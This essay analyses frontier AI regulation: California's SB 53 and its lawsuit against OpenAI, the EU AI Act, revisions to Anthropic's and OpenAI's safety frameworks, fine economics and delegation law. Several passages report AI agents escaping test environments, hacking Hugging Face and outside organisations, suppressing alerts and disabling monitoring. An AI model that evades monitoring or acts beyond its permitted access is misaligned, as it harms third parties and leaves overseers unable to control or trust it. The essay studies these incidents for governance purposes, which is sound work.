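SB 53 gives officials more information than the White House commitments did, but nearly all of it comes from the developer. This is a problem if the developer hides a breach or does not know about one. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later.

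OpenAI has since told the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these incidents itself, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI. METR has testified to Congress that many rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on instructions in the prompt to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor who worked only from the company's logs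 could miss such incidents.

Simpler breaches are easier to find. From 2028, Illinois will require an auditor to report whether a large developer has substantially complied with the framework rules, explain any material departure and assess the company's internal controls. According to METR, the developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, but can insist that the auditor read the documents on its premises and make no copies. An auditor with that access should notice if a promised test never took place.

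In California, such news is most likely to come from an employee. SB 53 lets staff sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But an employee can report only what someone inside the company has noticed.

A mandated standard with government examiners on site would be the most enforceable, provided the examiners ran some tests themselves and kept records that neither the company nor its models could alter. The EU's rules come second because the Commission can test models and demand documents. Voluntary frameworks rank lower because they give outsiders no right to see anything.

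### What happened when states required plans

Requiring companies to write their own plans has changed behaviour in at least one field. Fourteen states adopted toxic-chemical laws that made factories review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at plants in those states with changes at plants elsewhere. Plants covered by the laws reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent relative to the others, but the difference faded about six years after a state adopted its law.

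This is better evidence than a set of scores without a comparison group, and it supports integration. The effect is notable because the planning laws generally left factories free to decide what to do. But using fewer toxic chemicals often saves a factory money, so managers can find changes through planning that they are glad to make. The effect may have faded because plants made the cheap improvements first and then had no reason to continue. Postponing a valuable AI model seldom saves a developer money, so a duty only to plan would probably achieve less.

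The plants reported their own pollution figures. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of such plans, notes that what plants report depends on whether regulators can verify it. Still, researchers could count pounds of chemicals. Frontier AI has no equivalent measure, so California could not easily tell whether its law was reducing risk or whether an early effect had worn off.

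### The Boeing 737 MAX

A public standard can also fail if officials depend on the company to tell them whether it has complied. In the United States, an airliner cannot enter service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. Supporters of a mandated AI standard want this kind of approval before release. But the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make many of the findings needed for certification on its behalf.

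Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two aircraft crashed after false readings repeatedly triggered the software, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The FAA had detailed rules and could have refused the certificate, but it lacked knowledge about the MCAS software, which Boeing had made more powerful during development. When it settled a federal criminal charge in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements about that change. The group left MCAS out of its report, and pilots' manuals did not explain it. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes blamed Boeing's concealment and technical assumptions, and faulted the FAA for weak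 oversight of the work it had delegated.

One case cannot show how often delegation fails. American regulators relied on delegation through years when fatal airline accidents in the country were very rare, and the FAA could not have replaced all of Boeing's engineers with its own. For AI, the case supports ARI's proposal that government should never delegate the judgement of whether a safeguard is adequate. It also shows that keeping this judgement within government is not enough if officials see only the results the developer chooses to show them.

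### California's case against OpenAI

California sued the frontier developer OpenAI over its safety practices under older, more general laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He then broadened his inquiries to other cybersecurity incidents involving the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he sued on 16 November 2026. His first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. His second is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it threatens a considerable number of people. The complaint's title page cites the laws behind these two claims and does not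 mention SB 53.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the July attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. Most incidents that developers must report involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and a break-in at a software company usually involves none of these. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI has proposed closing part of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

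OpenAI's promises still matter in the case because the state alleges that the company assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state can use a broken promise as evidence of deception, as it could if frameworks were voluntary. A violation of SB 53 could in principle support the claim as well, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices. The state has therefore used general law to challenge conduct that the specialised statute apparently did not cover, but no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

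The case also shows that an official with legal powers may take a long time to learn what happened. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with published information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The EU AI Act addresses this problem more directly. A provider that fails to answer a formal request from the Commission, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine with the same 3 per cent ceiling as the fine for breaking its safety duties.

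Private groups are also testing the general law. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which will be difficult for organisations that were not attacked by an AI agent.

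California may add a more direct power. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

### Whether a breach pays

A developer that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than it expects to pay. Let G be the gain from the breach, F the fine, and p the probability that the developer actually has to pay it. The fine deters only if:

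p × F > G

A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could gain $100 million by releasing a model before finishing a safeguard that the law requires. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum, it would come out $99 million ahead. The violation would still have been profitable under the $10 million maximum in an earlier version of SB 53.

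In the EU, the fine could reach 3 per cent of turnover, or $600 million. With a fine that large, the breach is no longer profitable once p exceeds one in six.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for one violation | $1 million | $600 million |
| Probability needed to deter a $100 million gain | None is high enough | More than 1 in 6 |
| Probability needed if the developer also has to give up the gain | More than 99 per cent | More than 1 in 7 |

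A p of one in six may be hard to reach because it combines several uncertain events. Someone has to discover the breach, the Commission has to establish that it violated the Act, and the fine has to survive in court. If each of these has an even chance once the one before it has happened, p is one in eight and the expected fine is $75 million, which is too little to deter the breach. The Commission may also impose less than the maximum. A fine of 1 per cent of turnover would deter this breach only if p were above one half.

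The gain from an early release may also be larger. This developer earns $100 million in revenue in less than two days. If an early release were worth $700 million, the largest EU fine would not deter the developer even if payment were certain.

The calculation omits several things that could make a breach cost more. SB 53 sets its maximum penalty per violation, and no court has decided how to count violations. If each day without the safeguard counted as a separate violation, 30 days could cost the developer $30 million, still well below the gain. California's penalty alone would make the breach unprofitable only if the developer paid the maximum for more than 100 violations. New York's and Illinois's penalties would add to the total but are similar in size.

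Lawsuits under other laws can add to these costs. In its case against OpenAI, California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK. With two named defendants, that is $5,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be far more. But surrendering profits only returns a company to where it would have been without the misconduct, and a company that isn't caught keeps them. The last row of the table shows that this remedy and a $1 million fine together deter our developer only if it is almost certain to be caught.

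Damage to a company's reputation is harder to estimate. A bank or government department might cancel a contract with a developer found to have ignored its own safety rules, and engineers might leave. These losses could exceed any Californian fine, and they are the main sanction for breaking a voluntary promise. They depend on outsiders learning of the breach and having a better alternative. If every major developer has lost control of its agents, as OpenAI suggests, a customer has less reason to switch.

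An order to stop using a product can cost a company more than a fine. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing many billions of dollars, while the criminal penalty in its 2021 settlement was about $244 million. The Commission can order a recall, but SB 53 allows only penalties, which is probably one reason Bonta chose claims that let a judge order changes. If half of the hypothetical developer's revenue came from its newest model, withdrawing that model for one month would cost it about $830 million in sales, more than the largest fine the EU could impose.

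## Which arrangement adapts to new risks

Supporters of company-written frameworks value their flexibility because even a perfectly enforced rule fails if it was written for last year's models. That flexibility lets a developer add a safeguard when a new danger appears, but it also lets the developer drop one that has become expensive. The public has much more to gain from the first use than from the second.

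Developers can usually add safeguards under either voluntary frameworks or statutory requirements, because few laws forbid extra caution. The two arrangements differ mainly in how quickly they get reluctant developers to add a safeguard and in what happens when a developer wants to drop one.

Loosening a safety commitment can improve it. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full rounds of testing from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. If that is right, a ban on all loosening would have kept a worse rule in place.

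### What the revisions changed

Most revisions of the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks tightened some commitments and loosened others.

| Revision | Added or tightened | Removed or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for models that speed up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tests fixed in advance; the three-month interval |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for models that help state weapons programmes | A promise to define the next level's tests early |
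| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | A separate category for AI self-improvement; reports on safeguards | Persuasion as a tracked risk; safeguards may change if a rival's are weaker |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing of note | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders, at the security level called ASL-3 |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; public safety goals; a category for sabotage by AI | The commitment to pause; a unilateral promise of stronger security |

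### Anthropic before and after version 3.0

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards the company had to have in place once a model reached a given capability. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments are modest. For example, it will at least maintain its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation for the industry.

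The policy still requires a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second case, Anthropic must match their safeguards before it continues. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to copy any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it need not delay a model to do so.

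Anthropic's revision changed the threshold for automated AI research. Under version 2.2, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 has a single, higher threshold, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A model between the two thresholds would have required the written explanation under version 2.2 but doesn't trigger the new duty.

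Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, reports that Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could force a very burdensome response.

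The pause had always been conditional. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version set a much lower bar, requiring only that a competitor had reached or was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not follow, but now starts from weaker ones that it raises if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

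Williams and Freund, who give their own views and not the centre's, disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and they think it is better for the company to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They worry that the company still largely grades its own work, and that competitors will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

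Williams and Freund's argument for honesty is convincing as a comparison between two voluntary policies, but it does not show that a pause would be unworkable under a rule that also bound Anthropic's competitors. They say that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation. Anthropic writes in the policy that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

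### OpenAI's clause on riskier competitors

OpenAI added a similar escape route in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it:

- rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- finds that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
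- keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership can reject the recommendations of the internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the decision. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an analysis of which actions the framework requires, requests or allows, concludes that the chief executive could unilaterally deploy dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers had done so. This conclusion is about what the wording permits and is not evidence that OpenAI has used the clause.

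The third condition also has a weakness that gets worse as more companies adopt such clauses. Once one unsafe model is available, each further unsafe model may add little to the total risk. Every developer could then truthfully say that its own adjustment made almost no difference, even if the whole industry had abandoned its safeguards.

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. Fortune (2025) reported that this made testing a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its criteria, which require, among other things, that a harm be measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and pointed out that the first version's highest threshold had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a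 belief.

A year later, OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back in the governance framework it wrote for California and the EU, because signatories of the EU code must consider it. Similarly, version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy dropped its reference to cyber operations, which had been under assessment, but the company's compliance framework covers cyberattacks. Within months, an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. At both companies, the document written for regulators covers a risk that the voluntary one had set aside. However, the legal lists of risks do not guarantee much action. OpenAI has not yet defined risk tiers for manipulation and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

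### Adding safeguards under pressure

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows that a company can also add expensive safeguards beyond those its voluntary framework requires. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company had paused some training and much of its research on Astra until the work could meet a tougher security standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

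OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach was not its only reason for the changes, but they came a month after it, when legislators were already considering binding rules. The changes are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do without such pressure.

The episode also exposed a gap in the framework's strictest rule. If a model reached the "Critical" level, the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not say what those safeguards were. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI had therefore decided both when the model crossed the threshold and what would end the halt, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had followed the rule.

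### Whether all three leading developers have retreated

ARI claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments over the past two years. It does not name the developers or give examples in that statement, but presumably means Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The claim is clearly true of Anthropic, which withdrew its commitment to pause. It is also true of OpenAI, which made persuasion testing optional and allowed itself to adjust its safeguards. The case against Google is weaker. The complaint that it released Deep Think without new risk evaluations depended on how its framework was interpreted, and two months later Google clarified when it reassesses new versions of a model.

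ARI's claim also leaves out what the developers added. Its conclusion still holds, because no outside body could have stopped any of the withdrawals. Even the Commission had no enforcement powers until August 2026.

### How fast public rules move

Companies make small changes to their rules much faster than governments do, but their major rewrites have taken about as long as California took to pass a law.

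| Change | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.1 to 2.2 | March 2025 | May 2025 | 6 weeks |
| California's SB 53, introduction to effect | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | September 2023 | October 2024 | 13 months |
| EU AI Act, adoption to safety duties | May 2024 | August 2025 | 15 months |
| OpenAI, first version to second | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 months |
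| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | May 2025 | February 2026 | 9 months |

The comparison makes legislatures look somewhat faster than they are. California had already spent a session on SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed a little over three months before the legislature took up SB 53. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so more than five years passed before it could enforce the safety duties. The EU code was ready only a month before those duties began. A company can make an urgent change overnight if its executives agree, whereas a legislature has to find a majority again.

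A numerical threshold written into statute adapts especially poorly. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds each year. A dangerous capability that required 10^26 operations in 2025 would need about 10^25 in 2027, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 would miss the model. OpenAI gave a similar reason for revising its framework in 2025, noting that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Cheaper chips could also bring harmless models over the threshold.

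The EU partly avoids this problem because the AI Office can designate a model below its threshold. A legislature could likewise let a regulator adjust the threshold, or base coverage on a company's AI spending as well as the size of a single training run. The threshold matters less if it is only used to determine which developers must test their models, with the required safeguards then based on the test results.

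### How specific a requirement should be

The speed of legislation matters less if statutes contain only requirements that are likely to last. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for identifying them. A requirement can be a principle, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, or a rule that prescribes a particular action. Rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking, while principles last longer but leave more room for dispute.

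Four questions set the limit on how specific a requirement should be:

1. How well do people understand the risk?
2. Is it clear what action would reduce it?
3. How important is legal certainty?
4. How far do the companies' interests match the public's?

Four more questions help to decide whether a legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the details:

1. Who has the expertise and information?
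2. How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that?
3. Whose interests match the aim of the regulation?
4. Can the higher body oversee the lower one?

Schuett and colleagues apply the method to model evaluation and conclude that the requirement should stay general for now, even in voluntary standards. A test is only useful if it draws out everything the model can do, for example by giving it tools or further training. The best techniques for doing this change quickly and differ between models, and the developer's staff know them best. By contrast, Schuett and colleagues would make reporting requirements quite specific, because governments know what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it.

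Evaluation before release involves several decisions, and the answers to the questions differ for each. The work could be divided as follows.

| Decision | Suitable form | Who should write the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to test before release | Fixed rule | Legislature |
| Which severe risks to test for | List that can grow | Regulator, with a minimum in statute |
| How to draw out the model's abilities | General principle | Developer, subject to the regulator's review |
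| What to report | Detailed rule | Regulator |
| Which result blocks release | Principle at first, a number where tests are reliable | Regulator |

A legislature can require testing because that duty is unlikely to become obsolete. It should not prescribe the prompts or tools used in the tests, which might be useless by the time the law takes effect. A regulator should maintain the list of risks to test for because new dangers appear between legislative sessions, but a minimum list in statute would stop the regulator or a developer from quietly dropping biological weapons from it. Developers know the most about how to draw out a model's abilities, but they also gain the most from a reassuring result, so someone else should be able to reject their testing method.

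The method does not settle every case, and Schuett and colleagues admit that a conflict between private and public interests could favour either principles or rules. Companies might interpret a principle in their own favour, but they might also exploit loopholes in a rule, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. Schuett and colleagues expect AI regulation to move from general principles to detailed rules, but American nuclear regulation did the reverse. It began with detailed rules and became more general from the 1990s, after those rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident.

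Their recommendation also depends on a capable regulator. They pair general principles with close oversight, and suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. SB 53 gives developers the freedom of general principles, but no agency judges how they use it. A legislature that cannot fund close oversight has a stronger reason to write detailed rules, even if some of them will become outdated.

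### Making it harder to weaken a framework

The simplest restraint is to make a developer publish its reasons for a change. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 let outsiders identify what it had removed and dispute the reasoning, but publishing the explanation did not restore the pause. Anthropic also says it will "strive" not to lower its public safety goals merely because it has failed to meet them. This rule restricts lowering the goals, but only Anthropic enforces it.

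A notice period gives critics time to act before a change takes effect. A law could let a developer strengthen its framework immediately but require 60 days' notice before weakening it. The notice only delays the change unless someone can use the time to oppose it, such as a customer who might leave or a regulator who can object.

A stronger option is to require a regulator's approval before a developer weakens its framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework combined additions with removals, so a regulator would have to consider them separately. Anthropic could have started its risk reports at once, but it would have had to wait for a decision before withdrawing its commitment to pause. The regulator could also approve an improvement such as less frequent but better testing, if the developer showed that the new testing caught dangerous abilities at least as well.

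If the regulator is short of staff, it matters whether a proposed change is approved or refused when the regulator misses its deadline. Approval by default will let nearly every change through, while refusal by default will keep useless procedures in force. A sensible compromise would be to approve changes to testing schedules by default and refuse changes to thresholds, safeguards or conditions for halting.

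Regulatory approval would also address the competitor problem better than OpenAI's clause does. A regulator could check whether a competitor had released a dangerous model, and consider the effect of every developer lowering its safeguards at once. It could order a competitor within its jurisdiction to improve its safeguards. A foreign developer might be outside that jurisdiction, so the regulator would still need a procedure for temporary exceptions.

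Developers may promise less if they need permission to withdraw a promise. A statutory minimum limits this problem because a company cannot avoid it by writing a weaker framework. The minimum should cover the duties least likely to become outdated, such as testing for listed risks and not releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable, while a regulator updates the rest.

Of the existing arrangements, the EU's comes closest to letting developers add safeguards freely while limiting their freedom to remove them. Developers must send changes to the AI Office and cannot remove the duties in Article 55, but they do not need approval to weaken their safeguards. SB 53 does little more than make changes public, and a purely voluntary framework has only the limits its developer chooses. A mandated standard would best prevent developers from weakening safeguards on their own, but it would be slow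 to require new ones unless its regulator could update it without new legislation.

Rules about amendments also miss changes that don't alter a framework's text. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed the most severe risks, in late July 2026, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report citing the Financial Times. Other teams took over the work, and the framework stayed in force. The reorganisation may have spread responsibility more widely or reduced the attention those risks received, but no amendment rule would have required OpenAI to explain which. A regulator would have to ask how much staff and computing power were assigned to each commitment, and be told when either fell.

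## Who has the authority to write the rules

A regulator that can stop a developer from weakening its safety framework decides how much risk the developer may impose on other people. Someone has to make that decision under any arrangement, and developers mostly make it now. Critics dispute their right to make it, even when they decide well.

### Three grounds for authority

Rule-makers can claim authority on three grounds. The first is that an elected body gave them the task or the people affected had a say in the rules. The second is that they understand the danger and their rules reduce it. The third is that their procedure is fair, because they give reasons for their decisions and let people challenge those decisions before someone independent.

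A rule-maker may have the authority to write a rule but not the ability to write a good one, or the reverse. An elected legislature could enact a useless threshold for biological risk, and an engineer could write an excellent one that nobody else had approved.

| | Authorisation and participation | Competence and results | Fair procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated standard | Strong if a legislature sets the aims and the public can comment | Depends on whether the public body can recruit experts | Strong if the body publishes its reasons and courts can review them |
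| Company framework binding under SB 53 | The legislature created the duty, but the company writes the content alone | The company knows its models best, but no agency checks whether its rules are adequate | The company must explain changes, but nobody outside can reject them |
| EU code | The EU legislature created the duty, and many groups commented on the code | Outside experts wrote the code, companies add detail, and the AI Office can test models | Companies justify their decisions to the AI Office, but the public sees only summaries |
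| Voluntary pledge | None beyond the company | The company knows its models best, but it judges its own rules | Whatever the company offers |

A standard mandated by a public body has the strongest claim to authority overall, but only if that body works openly. The officials who wrote the White House's confidential testing scheme answer to an elected president, yet the public cannot read their criteria and so cannot challenge them.

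Developers' best claim to authority is their competence, but they have little record of results to support it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers follow their frameworks. Most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and there are no standardised external audits.

A developer may be the best judge of whether its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone cause an epidemic. But expertise is not enough to decide whether that chance is worth taking, because that depends on how much weight other people's lives should have against the model's benefits.

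### Companies as their own judges

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that voluntary frameworks fail because developers define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. Rost calls this "self-referential opacity". A court can order a company to disclose information it keeps secret, but publishing a framework does not solve the problem Rost describes, because the company still decides what counts as safe and no outside body is responsible for acting on what it publishes.

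Rost borrows a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to see what a company does, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost finds that voluntary commitments meet none of these conditions. When Anthropic loosened its policy in May 2025, for example, no outside body could require the company to justify the change.

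Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI on six criteria. The table gives the ratings of three arrangements on four of them.

| | Voluntary commitments | EU AI Act | US Food and Drug Administration rules for AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public justification of decisions | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | Failing | Strained | Strong |
| Outside power to correct or halt a system | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
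| Affected people's power to contest decisions | Failing | Strained | Adequate |

One person developed the criteria and made these judgements. The European ratings cover the whole AI Act, including its rules on facial recognition, and predate the Commission's power to enforce frontier developers' duties. Rost also concedes that voluntary commitments may do badly either because frontier models are hard to evaluate or because the commitments are weak institutions. Even the second explanation alone would weaken the case for letting developers write their own rules.

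Developers are more accountable to governments now that California has sued OpenAI and the AI Office can demand a developer's reasoning. But OpenAI did not have to justify its thresholds to any American official before it ran the tests that led to the lawsuit.

### What a legislature authorises

California's legislature passed SB 53 knowing that developers would write their own frameworks, so one can argue that voters' representatives have approved the arrangement. Legislatures often give legal force to terms that private parties write. For example, the law makes contracts binding without requiring legislators to approve every clause.

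This argument justifies the duty to publish and follow a framework, but it does much less to justify the framework's content. The parties to a contract agree to its terms, whereas a developer's biological threshold exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. Legislators would have authorised that threshold only if they had approved it, set limits on it or appointed someone to check it. SB 53 lets a developer double its accepted risk a year after the vote, even though no legislator would have voted on the new figure.

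A legislature may deliberately let companies decide what their safety frameworks contain, and voters can judge it for that. But choosing not to regulate a company's threshold doesn't give that threshold any more democratic approval.

Lawmakers can therefore authorise the content of frameworks to a greater or lesser degree. The European Parliament and the member states' governments went further than California by enacting a duty to mitigate systemic risks and giving the Commission power to enforce it. The FRONTIER Act would have a federal official set minimum content for frameworks. Under a mandated standard, officials would probably still choose most of the thresholds, but within aims set by the legislature.

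### Explanations that leave out changes

Fair procedure requires that people know what a developer has changed, so they can challenge it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification for a material change, but not a list of the commitments that changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions with what the developers had said about each revision.

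For 30 per cent of the material changes, the developer's account did not even mention the type of commitment affected. For another 34 per cent, it mentioned the commitment or its type but not how it had changed. Developers' accounts failed to identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

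Of the changes Zhu traced, three-quarters weakened or removed a commitment. This is probably somewhat high, because Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in some way. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, including on Anthropic's own documents. Zhu then reviewed about a third of the entries individually, and no second person coded them independently.

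Publishing a marked-up copy that shows every change in a revision takes little effort, and Anthropic has done so for its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. It is less open about its compliance framework, which, unlike the policy, has legal force. Anthropic lists the changes across the framework's four versions but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list.

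The Food and Drug Administration's process for AI medical devices offers a model for giving outsiders a say as well as information. A device maker can agree with the agency in advance on which later changes it may make freely, and any other change needs a new review. Rost suggests a similar rule for AI frameworks, under which a developer could update its testing tools freely but would have to ask before raising a threshold.

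### Private rules under American law

The private nondelegation doctrine, a US constitutional rule, bars the federal government from giving a private person or company governmental power without supervising how they use it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two Supreme Court cases. In 1936, the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners agree on wages and hours that also bound smaller producers. Four years later, it upheld an amended law that let producers only propose prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change.

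The Court applied the same distinction in 2025 to a private company that helps run a telephone subsidy fund. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* reports that the Court held, by six votes to three, that the company gave only non-binding advice and the Federal Communications Commission made the decisions. Challengers had complained that the agency rubber-stamped the company's figures, but the Court answered that the agency's consent was enough "regardless of how freely given". The law firm Venable (2025) reports that Justice Jackson doubted whether the doctrine should exist.

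The private nondelegation doctrine is a weak basis for challenging SB 53, because SB 53 is a state law and delegates no federal power. The doctrine would matter more for a federal law such as the FRONTIER Act. Even then, a developer that rewrites its framework changes only its own duties, whereas the coal producers in Carter v. Carter Coal could bind their competitors. The attorney general decides whether to sue, and a court decides whether the developer broke the law.

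An industry-wide code would be more vulnerable. If Congress made the common standards planned under the White House accord binding on every developer and gave no agency power to change them, a new competitor could make much the same complaint as the small coal producers.

Private enforcement carries a separate risk, as a dispute about horse racing shows. Congress let a private body write national rules on doping and racetrack safety, and at first the FTC could not overrule its policies. When people objected to the body's horseshoe rule, the FTC said it had no power to question the body's view. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this fixed the problem with the rules (Duncan, 2026). But the court struck down the body's power to investigate, search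 and fine people without the FTC's approval.

The Sixth Circuit disagreed, partly because the FTC could review penalties and restrict investigations through its own rules. Petitions asking the Supreme Court to settle the matter were pending in September 2026. Until the Court does, a federal AI law would be safer if private evaluators only advised an agency and the agency decided whether to fine a developer or stop a release.

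### The California logging case

State law may offer a better argument against company-written rules. California once let timber owners write the rules for logging. Each district had a five-member committee, with four members from the industry. A rule could go to the State Board of Forestry only after approval by the owners of two-thirds of the private timberland represented in the vote. The board could accept or reject the rule but could not write one.

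In *Bayside Timber Co. v. Board of Supervisors* (Elkington, 1971), a California appeal court held this delegation unconstitutional. The legislature had to settle fundamental issues itself and provide safeguards against abuse of any power it delegated, but it had given the timber owners no standards for preventing erosion or floods. The court held that the delegation also denied due process to the public, whereas the earlier cases had mostly concerned harm to competitors. The legislature had added two environmental members to each committee in 1970, but this did not cure the defect.

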